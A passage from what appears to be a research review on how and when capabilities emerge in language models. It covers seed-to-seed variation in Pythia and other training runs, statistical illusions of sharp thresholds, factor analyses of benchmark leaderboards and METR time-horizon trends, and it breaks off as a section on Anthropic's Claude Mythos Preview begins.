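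The checkpoints are also too far apart, at roughly 20 billion tokens, to distinguish skills that emerge together from skills that emerge shortly after one another. The spacing may be nearer 50 billion tokens in the longest runs, since Liu and colleagues also report using about 20 checkpoints per model over as much as a trillion tokens.

Training a model on formal logic before ordinary text can change when it acquires skills. Cheng and colleagues first trained a model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, written in symbols, and tested it on 17 of the simple and composite tasks. It reached an average accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than a model trained without the logic. By the end of training, it averaged 87.4%, against 77.3% for the other model. The benefit was clearest for word forms, reading comprehension and composites, so the logic training probably changed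 some of the lags between tasks as well as making all the skills emerge earlier.

Liu and colleagues chose tasks that a one-billion-parameter model could eventually do, and all their checkpoints come from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Current models get much of their skill at long tasks from later training. Companies deliberately choose the mix of examples for that later training, and the mix may differ a great deal between them. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with models above 13 billion parameters.

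### Shared phases of word prediction

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) provides broader evidence of a common sequence in how models predict words. It covers 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models include transformers and two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV, which process text without standard attention.

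Three simple measures together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words, and at least half of it at every point after the first steps of training. The measures were how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words in the training text (its *5-gram* probability), and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it.

All the models went through the same three phases. At first, their predictions increasingly followed how common each word is. Then the influence of word frequency fell while that of 5-gram probability rose. In the last phase, both began to level off. Larger models moved further away from word frequency than smaller ones. The larger Pythia models also began to do better than the smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the last phase.

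Random seeds made very little difference to this sequence. Michaelov and colleagues also trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onward their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more, even between different kinds of network. They conclude that the phases may depend more on the task of predicting the next word than on the network's design. This fits the idea that the order of learning comes largely from the text, where learning common words and short patterns improves predictions fastest.

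The phases describe how a model predicts words in general, not when it acquires any particular ability. They again show that models can develop in the same order but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models the smaller one was earlier. Counting tokens instead of steps didn't make the timing more consistent. Models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, generally reached the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each step contained only about a quarter as many tokens.

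## The same model trained from different random starts

Michaelov and colleagues found that changing the random seed hardly affects the general course of a language model's word predictions during training. But the seed can matter a great deal for a single ability. Some otherwise identical models learn an ability early in training, some late and some never, so several researchers have concluded that emergence is partly random. The seed might affect whether a run learns an ability, when it learns it, or which of two abilities it learns first, and the evidence differs for each.

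### Runs that split into two groups

Zhao, Qin and colleagues, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, they had the networks write their answers backwards, starting with the units digit, and gave them hints showing which digits belonged together. They trained 200 networks of each size from different random seeds, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

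At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly could not, with few networks in between. A distribution with two peaks like this is called *bimodal*, and its average describes single runs poorly. If half the runs score 0% and half score 90%, the average is 45%, which is far from any run's score.

As the networks got larger, the share that scored above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score within that group. The only abrupt change came among the smallest networks. None succeeded with fewer than three layers (in the depth experiment) or two attention heads per layer (in the width experiment), but a successful group appeared as soon as networks reached that size. Zhao and colleagues call this size the minimum capacity for the task. It is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

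On a second task, counting from one number to another, average accuracy on long sequences first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but the average fell at first because fewer runs succeeded.

### How one run per size produces a false threshold

Large models are expensive to train, so researchers usually train only one at each size. The table shows how this can affect the size at which they first see an ability whose chance of appearing rises steadily with size. The last column gives the chance that a researcher who trains one model per size, from smallest to largest, first sees the ability at the size in that row.

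| Model size | Chance that a run learns the ability | Chance that the ability first appears here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 32% |
| 4 | 70% | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 9% |

The researcher could easily conclude that the ability emerges at size 2, 3 or 4. In 57% of cases, every model below some size fails and every model from that size up succeeds. This looks like convincing evidence of a sharp threshold, although nothing changes abruptly at that size. Training several models per size and reporting the most common result doesn't solve the problem, because that result switches from failure to success wherever the chance of success passes 50%.

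GPT-3's arithmetic scores also come from one model per size, so nobody knows how much the reported thresholds of 13 and 175 billion parameters depend on the random start.

Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that all-or-nothing scoring produces many apparent jumps. Exact-match scoring is all-or-nothing, so it might also split runs into two groups. Zhao and colleagues checked this by taking the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaging it over all the answers. This measure changes smoothly as a network improves, but the runs still formed two clusters. In their view, the jump between one model and the next can be real even though the size at which it happens depends partly on chance.

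### Eighty restarts of a language model

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. The table shows the results for the version with 0.5 billion parameters.

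| Share of MMLU in the mixture | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | Near 0% in one group, 25% or more in the other |
| Over 20% | Around 25% or more in every run |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The runs near zero were failing to answer in the required format, so the runs differed mainly in whether they had learned to give a valid answer. With the 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format in every run. The smaller model's loss on the exam was also split, and a statistical test found that a distribution with one peak would look this divided less than one time in a thousand. The distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak, so the split did not come from some runs training badly overall.

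These 80 runs are less independent than 80 models trained from scratch, because they all started with the same lower layers. They show that whether a model recovers a skill it once had can depend on chance. Chance could affect the outcome much more or less often when a model first learns the skill.

### When abilities appeared in 50 Pythia runs

Baherwani and colleagues measured when abilities appeared during training in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. Each test was a single prompt. In the copying test, the prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. They counted a model as passing a test from the first checkpoint where it gave the right token the highest probability.

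At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models passed the copying test, but some smaller models never did. Larger models passed earlier on average, though models of the same size passed at very different training steps. Results were broadly similar on three other tests: completing a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people received something. Many models never passed the last test.

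They then asked what a model lacks just before it gains an ability. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that passed and recorded where each head attended. They then ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, which had failed, and forced some of its heads to attend to the same places, leaving everything else unchanged. Doing this with the 16 most helpful heads recovered most of the later checkpoint's confidence in the right answer. The earlier checkpoint could evidently use the information once its heads attended to the right places.

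This brings an ability forward by only one checkpoint, which is at most 1,000 steps for most of a Pythia run, so it doesn't show that the rest of the network was ready long before. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by how much each one helped on the same prompt, which makes success more likely.

A single prompt is a narrow test of an ability. The researchers found that even within one run, a model learned to solve different copying prompts at different times. In seven of the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of most important heads for different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for sets chosen at random. So a model can learn to solve two prompts at different steps even when they rely on some of the same heads. The researchers suggest that a model may learn how to copy at one point in training and learn to recognize particular prompts as ones that call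 for copying at other points.

### Sixteen tasks of the same kind

Real tasks differ from one another, so it is hard to tell how much luck affects when a model learns each one. Baherwani and colleagues avoid this with an artificial problem they call a *linear map*, which has 16 subtasks of the same kind and difficulty. The network receives 16 random bits, and each subtask is to compute one output bit, which is 1 if an odd number of its own three inputs are 1. One output might depend on inputs 2, 7 and 11, and another on inputs 1, 7 and 16. Every training example trains the network on all 16 subtasks.

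During training, the loss of a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Each drop happened because the network learned the rule for one output. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads that had been attending about equally to all the inputs began to attend to the three correct inputs.

The order and timing varied from run to run, but Baherwani and colleagues don't quantify the variation. They also seem to have drawn new rules for each run, so the rules as well as the seed may have contributed to the differences.

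The long waits between drops come from the structure of the task. If a network has found two of the three inputs for an output, its best guess is still right only half the time, because the third input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, and the network gets little signal that it is close until it has roughly the right three. When the researchers pushed the heads' attention toward the correct inputs, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so nearly all the time in ordinary training had gone into finding those inputs.

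A search like this spreads out the arrival times even if every target is equally hard to find. Suppose each rule takes 1,000 steps to find on average, the chance of finding it is the same at every step, and the 16 searches are independent. The first rule then arrives after about 63 steps on average and the last after about 3,400. These numbers are only illustrative, because learning in one real head can speed up or slow down learning in another.

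Equal difficulty is therefore no reason to expect capabilities to emerge together. The children who passed one version of the water task usually passed the others too, presumably because the same insight solved them all. In the linear map, however, each output needs its own attention pattern, and finding one doesn't give the model the next.

### Why similar difficulty makes the order random

Many other experiments have found a stable order, including the comparison of 91 simple skills across model families. The two sets of results are compatible if the abilities in those experiments differed more in difficulty. To see why, divide the time at which a run learns a task into three parts:

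time = task's average + run's overall delay + luck on this task

The overall delay makes a run slow on everything, so it can't change the order of two tasks. The order depends on whether the gap between their averages is larger than the variation due to luck. If that variation follows a bell curve with the same spread for both tasks, the chance that a run learns the easier task first is as follows.

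| Gap between averages, divided by the standard deviation of the luck | Easier task comes first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 98% |

With 16 tasks and no gaps between them, all of the roughly 21 trillion possible orders are equally likely. How stable the order is depends on the ratio in the first column, so a stable order could mean either that the tasks differ a lot or that chance has little effect on training.

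Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, directly measured how stable the order is. They trained 48 GPT-2 models, differing only in seed, on a collection of Wikipedia articles and gave them 96 language tests every 100 steps. They dated each ability to the step where a model reached 90% of its own final accuracy. Among the 64 tests on which all the models ended up above chance, the average correlation between two models' orders was 0.743. In the equation, this means the spread of the tests' average times was about 1.7 times the spread due to luck. At that ratio, the overall order is clear, but many neighboring tests can change places.

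A few abilities that emerge far apart in training should then appear in almost the same order every time, and they did. In 46 of the 48 models, subject-verb agreement emerged first in simple sentences, then in questions and then across relative clauses. If the order were random, about eight of the 48 would show it. Hebrew-speaking children learn to produce the matching kinds of sentence in the same order. Evanson and colleagues can't tell whether the later kinds take longer because they are more complex or because they are rarer in text.

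The frequency of skills alone can determine the order in which a network learns them, as it largely did for Michaud and colleagues' parity tasks. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) shows in theory that when some skills are much more common than others, a network can finish learning one before it makes visible progress on the next.

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) found that image-recognition networks trained from different random seeds learned to classify the same photographs first. They split 26 networks into two groups of 13 and compared how early each group learned each photograph. The correlation was 0.99, though two single networks would agree less, because averaging over 13 networks removes most of the random variation. The shared order vanished when the networks had to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of random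 points or memorize photographs with randomly shuffled labels. In both cases, little makes one example consistently easier than another. The order also mostly vanished for artificial striped patterns from 12 overlapping classes.

Equal difficulty could also explain why Xu's small networks learned squares before addition in some runs and after it in others. But this explanation is weak if researchers judge the tasks equally hard only because their order varied. Piaget's explanation of the conservation lags had the same weakness. To make predictions, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on when networks learn the tasks.

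One such measure is how often a task occurs in the training data. Baherwani and colleagues provide two more: the number of inputs a network has to search and the number that each output depends on. Their network could learn any rule with 8 input bits, but with 32 it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one input or on all of them.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

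In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues describe what appear to be the same 50 runs that Baherwani and colleagues used, but call the training of language models "largely stable". They judged stability mainly by average accuracy on standard benchmarks. Only two runs were clear outliers, both with 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in their loss.

The models agreed much less about individual questions. The researchers measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the models were still giving the same wrong answers. From about step 10,000 it stayed near 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

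Average scores can stay stable across runs because luck on individual questions cancels out. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of being able to answer each of 1,000 questions, independently of the others. Two runs will then differ on about half the questions, but their total scores will typically be within two or three percentage points of each other. A developer who sees only the totals could conclude that the seed doesn't matter, even though it determines which questions each run can answer.

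Some simple components appear at similar times across seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. It typically emerged around step 1,000, although the layer where it was strongest varied. The nearest earlier checkpoint is at step 512, so differences of a few hundred steps would be hard to see. Still, the result fits with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that induction heads form at similar times across seeds, and with Howe's success in forecasting induction from an early component. Attending to the previous token is useful almost everywhere in text, so training strongly favors it and reaches it easily.

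Runs can also go through the same phase to different degrees. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines nine training runs of a 160-million-parameter model on a test of choosing between names, one of which is repeated in the prompt. Every run did worse than chance for a period, but accuracy at the lowest point ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% across runs.

### Is a run that is early on one skill early on others?

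To predict a set of related abilities, it would be most useful to know whether a run that learns one of them early also learns the others early. A stable order can't settle this because, in the equation above, order depends on the tasks' averages and on luck, while learning everything early depends on the run's overall delay. One early ability is a strong sign that the others will be early too if runs differ a lot in overall delay and luck is small, but a weak sign if luck is large.

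Nobody appears to have measured whether the emergence times of two separate abilities in language models are correlated across many seeds, though the calculation would be simple. In Xu's two-task arithmetic networks, seeds that were slow on one task were also slow on the other, which hints at a correlation, but there were only three seeds per setting.

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* offers some indirect evidence on whether a run with a high average score is ahead on most of grammar. Models with similar average scores on BLiMP tended to succeed on the same tests, even when one was larger than the other, and scores on several tests of word forms improved together. But the study's correlations mainly reflect that some tests are harder than others for every model, so they could be high even if each seed's small leads and delays were unrelated from one test to the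 next.

Existing runs could help answer the question. Evanson and colleagues already have acquisition times for 64 tests in 48 models. PolyPythias has ten seeds at each size, which is probably too few for a precise answer. If the measured correlation were 0.6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.9 with ten runs, compared with about 0.4 to 0.75 with 48 runs.

### Do seed effects shrink with scale?

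For any one ability, larger models seem to depend less on luck. In the Pythia runs, they more reliably learned to copy. The larger Qwen model learned the exam format in every run on a mixture from which the smaller one learned it in only some runs. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that training searches for useful patterns in each attention head separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find a given pattern early. In the linear map, adding heads consistently lowered the final loss.

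Larger models also become more alike across seeds in their general predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained from different seeds. The predictions grew more alike until about step 256, then less alike until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. On rare tokens, models could end training further apart than they started.

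Other results don't fit a simple decline. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on moving the first auxiliary verb. Most three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences where the rules gave different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied one rule more consistently, and the seed determined which one.

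In PolyPythias, training varied most between seeds in the largest models. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to divide each run into phases. At 160 million parameters, the second phase change came at step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 800 steps between seeds. At 410 million, it came at step 35,000, with a standard deviation of 24,100 steps even after excluding two outlier runs. The researchers don't know why the larger models varied more. They also couldn't identify a bad run early, because reliably predicting its final performance took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

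Above a billion parameters, researchers have trained models from far fewer seeds, and they mostly report final scores instead of emergence times. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even though all eight saw the same data in the same order. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found more stability at 3 billion parameters, where the effect of an extra first stage of training went in the same direction for every category of task in all three seeds.

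Scaling up may mainly change which abilities depend on the random seed. A small model can't learn a hard ability with any seed, while a large enough one might learn it with every seed. The seed matters most in between, when the ability is close to the limit of what the model can learn. A larger model would then reliably learn abilities that a smaller one learns only with some seeds, but harder abilities would still depend on the seed. Testing this would take many seeds and frequent checkpoints at larger sizes. PolyPythias mentions one suitable set, ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024, but their checkpoints were not public.

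## Do benchmark scores rise together across released models?

Companies seldom train their largest models from more than one seed and rarely publish checkpoints, but they do publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Researchers therefore have scores for hundreds of finished models on dozens of benchmarks. These scores correlate so strongly that a single number per model accounts for most of the differences between models. But even when scores on two benchmarks are strongly correlated, models can pass one years before the other, so the correlation is weak evidence that abilities emerge together.

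### Counting the dimensions in a table of scores

The table gives invented scores for five models, released one year apart.

| Model | Coding | Math | Vision | Average | Coding minus vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 30 | 35 | 30 | −10 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | −20 |
| E | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 | 10 |

*Principal component analysis* puts every test on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Here that sum weights the three tests almost equally, so it ranks the models in the same order as their averages. It accounts for 87% of the variation. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In this table, the second sum is the difference between coding and vision. It accounts for the other 13%, so two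 numbers per model are enough to reconstruct every score.

Researchers often give the size of a component as an *eigenvalue*, in units of one test's worth of variation. The three tests have 3 units in total, with 2.6 in the first component and 0.4 in the second.

*Factor analysis* is similar, but it separates the variation a test shares with other tests from the variation specific to that test, such as the effects of noise or badly written questions. The factors are meant to explain only the shared part. A test's *loading* on a factor measures how closely the two are linked.

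With either method, researchers have to decide how many dimensions to keep. The *Kaiser rule* keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1. *Parallel analysis* keeps those whose eigenvalue is larger than random numbers in a table of the same shape would typically produce. The Kaiser rule would keep only the first component of the invented scores, although the difference between coding and vision is real. So when a study finds "one factor", there may still be other, smaller dimensions.

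### Evidence for one dominant dimension

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations. (One model can appear several times, at different reasoning settings.) The first component held 79.4% of the variation in scores, with an eigenvalue of 9.53, against 0.91 for the second. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. The two results are nearly the same fact. If every pair of *n* tests correlates at *r*, the first component's share is

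(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

which comes to 81% for 12 tests that correlate at 0.79.

The two studies are also not fully independent, because both use scores from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from the other end. They assumed a single dimension and tested how well it fit. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

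score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which put all of them on one scale, including models that had never taken the same test. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new scores come in.

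For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model, and that they assumed a single number for simplicity. The good fit makes the index a useful summary, but a second dimension as small as the one in the invented table would barely have reduced that fit.

### Evidence for more dimensions

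The formula predicts scores on some benchmarks badly. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic trained its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. Epoch AI has also described a second dimension in its benchmark data that separates coding from vision and mathematics.

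In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They gave the factors names such as long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks that look alike sometimes fell under different factors. For example, hard science questions fell under graduate-level reasoning and trivia questions under long-document comprehension. Two models with almost the same rating from human users (1322 and 1316) had quite different profiles across the eight factors.

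The number eight depends on the method. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule and also required the factors to account for 85% of the variation, and they don't claim eight is the only correct answer. The Kaiser rule is lenient when there are many tests and few models. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 17 eigenvalues would exceed the rule's cutoff of 1. They also assumed the factors were uncorrelated, which spreads any general ability across several of them. When Zhu extracted three factors and let them correlate, two of the three correlations were 0.67 and 0.72. However, Maimon and colleagues' tasks were more varied than those on the leaderboard, and their factors stayed much the same when they changed the set of tasks or models.

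Zhu looked for a second factor more rigorously, fixing four hypotheses before the analysis. Two failed, including the hypothesis that four *economic* benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools, would form their own factor after Zhu removed the trend over time. Parallel analysis kept only one factor. The small sample made this a hard test to pass. In the original scores, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to stand out from chance, but its eigenvalue was only 0.91. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one.

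Zhu got a different result when predicting each economic benchmark from the other 11 benchmarks. The plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 81%. This gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It also appeared for most of the non-economic benchmarks, so the extra structure isn't specific to economic skills. However, the gain appeared only with linear methods, and the plain average predicted better with methods based on decision trees. There is probably more than one dimension of capability, but the general one explains most of the variation on this leaderboard.

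### How the choice of tests and models inflates the common factor

The size of the first component depends partly on which tests researchers include. Suppose all coding tests correlate perfectly with one another, all vision tests do too, and coding and vision correlate at 0.6.

| Tests included | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | First component's share | Kaiser rule keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
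| 5 coding, 5 vision | 8.0 | 2.0 | 80% | Two |
| 9 coding, 1 vision | 9.4 | 0.6 | 94% | One |

The models and their abilities are the same in both rows, but replacing four vision tests with coding tests is enough to eliminate the second dimension under the Kaiser rule.

Something like this may have happened in the leaderboard studies. Zhu left the only benchmark with images, MMMU-Pro, out of the main analysis because including it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. Haznitrama and colleagues' factor analysis of ten benchmarks didn't include it either. Both studies therefore measured how strongly scores on mostly text-based tests correlate.

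Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their single factor as a sign that existing benchmarks are redundant. They adapted three tests from clinical psychology and gave them to ten models. The models generally did much better when a test was presented as text than as images. Scores on a picture-puzzle test were almost unrelated to average benchmark scores, with a correlation of 0.09. Ten models are too few to establish this, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Still, the result shows that scores on new kinds of test might not follow the general factor.

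The correlation between benchmark scores also depends on the range of models compared. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 2 to 12 because both increase with age, but the correlation would mostly vanish among children of exactly the same age. Differences in model size can produce correlations between benchmark scores in the same way. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) concluded that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard largely reflected the number of parameters. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size.

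Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Zhu's other failed hypothesis was that removing the effect of date would lower this factor's share of the common variation by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 0.1-point miss means little, because the uncertainty range ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. With only one configuration per model, the fall was 24 points. Zhu still reported the hypothesis as failed, because the 15-point threshold was planned for the main analysis.

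### Strongly correlated tests, passed years apart

Correlations don't measure how hard a test is. Suppose a score of at least 50 in the invented table counts as a pass. Model B is then the first to pass coding, and model C is the first to pass vision, a year later. If the vision test were harder and every model scored 20 points lower on it, all the correlations and both components would stay the same, but the first model to pass vision would be D, two years after B passed coding.

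Model E, the newest, would fail the harder vision test with a score of 45. D and E may come from different companies with different priorities. An ability that emerges in one released model may therefore be missing from a later one with a higher average score.

Even if a model's benchmark scores all depend on one capability number, as the Epoch scale assumes, leading models can reach 50% on one benchmark long before another. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. At that rate, leading models would reach 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 2.65 about 1.9 years (1.05 / 0.55) after one of difficulty 1.60. The lag is predictable as long as the growth rate holds and the difficulty of the harder benchmark is known. However, Ho and colleagues point out that the method probably overestimates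 the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models have done well, which is a problem for forecasting.

### Time horizons: similar growth from different starting points

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks models can complete. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks on which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR developed the measure for software tasks, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated it for other kinds of task. The table adds a later estimate from *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which used math problems that people usually solve by writing a program.

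| Kind of task | Latest data | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, math contests | Mid-2025 | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or web browser | March 2025 | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Mid-2025 | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Project Euler problems | March 2026 | 4.3 hours | About 75 days |

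In the first two rows, growth rates are similar but levels are far apart. The lag in time is the number of doublings in that gap multiplied by the doubling time. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take 23 months if horizons double every four months. This agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. Scores in the two areas would have correlated strongly during those two years because both were rising.

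The lag shrinks if growth speeds up. METR (2026) found that, on a newer set of tasks, the software horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If the computer-use horizon doubled at the same rate, it would cover the same 50-fold gap in about 16 months.

Driving differs in its growth rate. If software horizons double three times a year and driving horizons 0.6 times, the ratio between them grows about fivefold every year. Progress in software is then of little use for dating progress in driving, although both have improved every year.

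The measured gap in computer use may not have followed a smooth trend either. On one of the benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined, so fixing that one weakness could have closed much of the gap at once. METR also warned that it had too few areas with short horizons to know whether such areas tend to catch up or stagnate. People may be more likely to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would leave the slow areas out of the comparison.

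### How far to trust the horizons

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's software data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every 89 days, that would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by three and a half months. An error of this size is serious for some forecasts but too small to explain a 50-fold gap between areas.

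Equal doubling times may also not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks get for AI as the time people need for them increases. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of other kinds of task, an area with a horizon of a few minutes could quickly reach half an hour and then slow down, which the simple conversion from gap to lag would not account for.

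Benchmark trends may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from the Epoch index with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 15 months at the recent software rate. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected, so adding a constant 15 months to a benchmark forecast would probably be too optimistic. The projected horizons are extrapolations rather than measurements, so part of the gap may come from the method.

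The newest models are hard to place on the scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a warning, added in May 2026, that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because the task set has too few long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

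One explanation is that developers can train models directly on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as code and math, while judgment is harder to score. Two abilities that correlated across past models could therefore diverge as developers put more effort into the one that is easier to train.

### Why the correlations don't reveal a shared mechanism

Released models differ in size, date, training data and the amount their developers spent. Any of these differences can make abilities correlate without a common mechanism inside the network. For example, a company might buy more code every year to improve its models' programming, and more labeled images to improve their vision. Both scores would then rise every year and correlate almost perfectly. Within one training run, though, the two abilities might depend on different circuits and data, and either could emerge first.

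Zhu's adjustment for release date removes only part of this problem. The main factor still accounted for about 60% of the common variation afterward, so models released around the same time also differ in general capability. One would expect this if general progress within a run drives many abilities, but also if richer companies buy more of everything. Zhu also adjusted for training computation in the 58 configurations where it was known, but this didn't lower the factor's share any further. Data quality and later training remain possible causes.

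The opposite inference fails too. Syntactic attention mattered for learning grammar in BERT, although it didn't correlate with grammar scores across finished models.

A more direct test would be to run all the benchmarks on closely spaced checkpoints from several training runs with different seeds, and check which scores rise during the same intervals.

Correlations between benchmark scores across finished models are more useful for estimating an ability that nobody has tested yet. In Zhu's data, the average of the other benchmarks predicted scores on an economic benchmark with a typical error of about half a standard deviation. A developer could use such an estimate to decide which dangerous abilities to test first in a new model. The estimate would be least reliable when one ability pulls ahead of the rest, as hacking did in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

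## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in hacking ability and what came with it

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at breaking into software. Anthropic also published both models' scores in many other areas, so outsiders can compare how much hacking and other abilities changed from one model to the next.

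### What Anthropic reported

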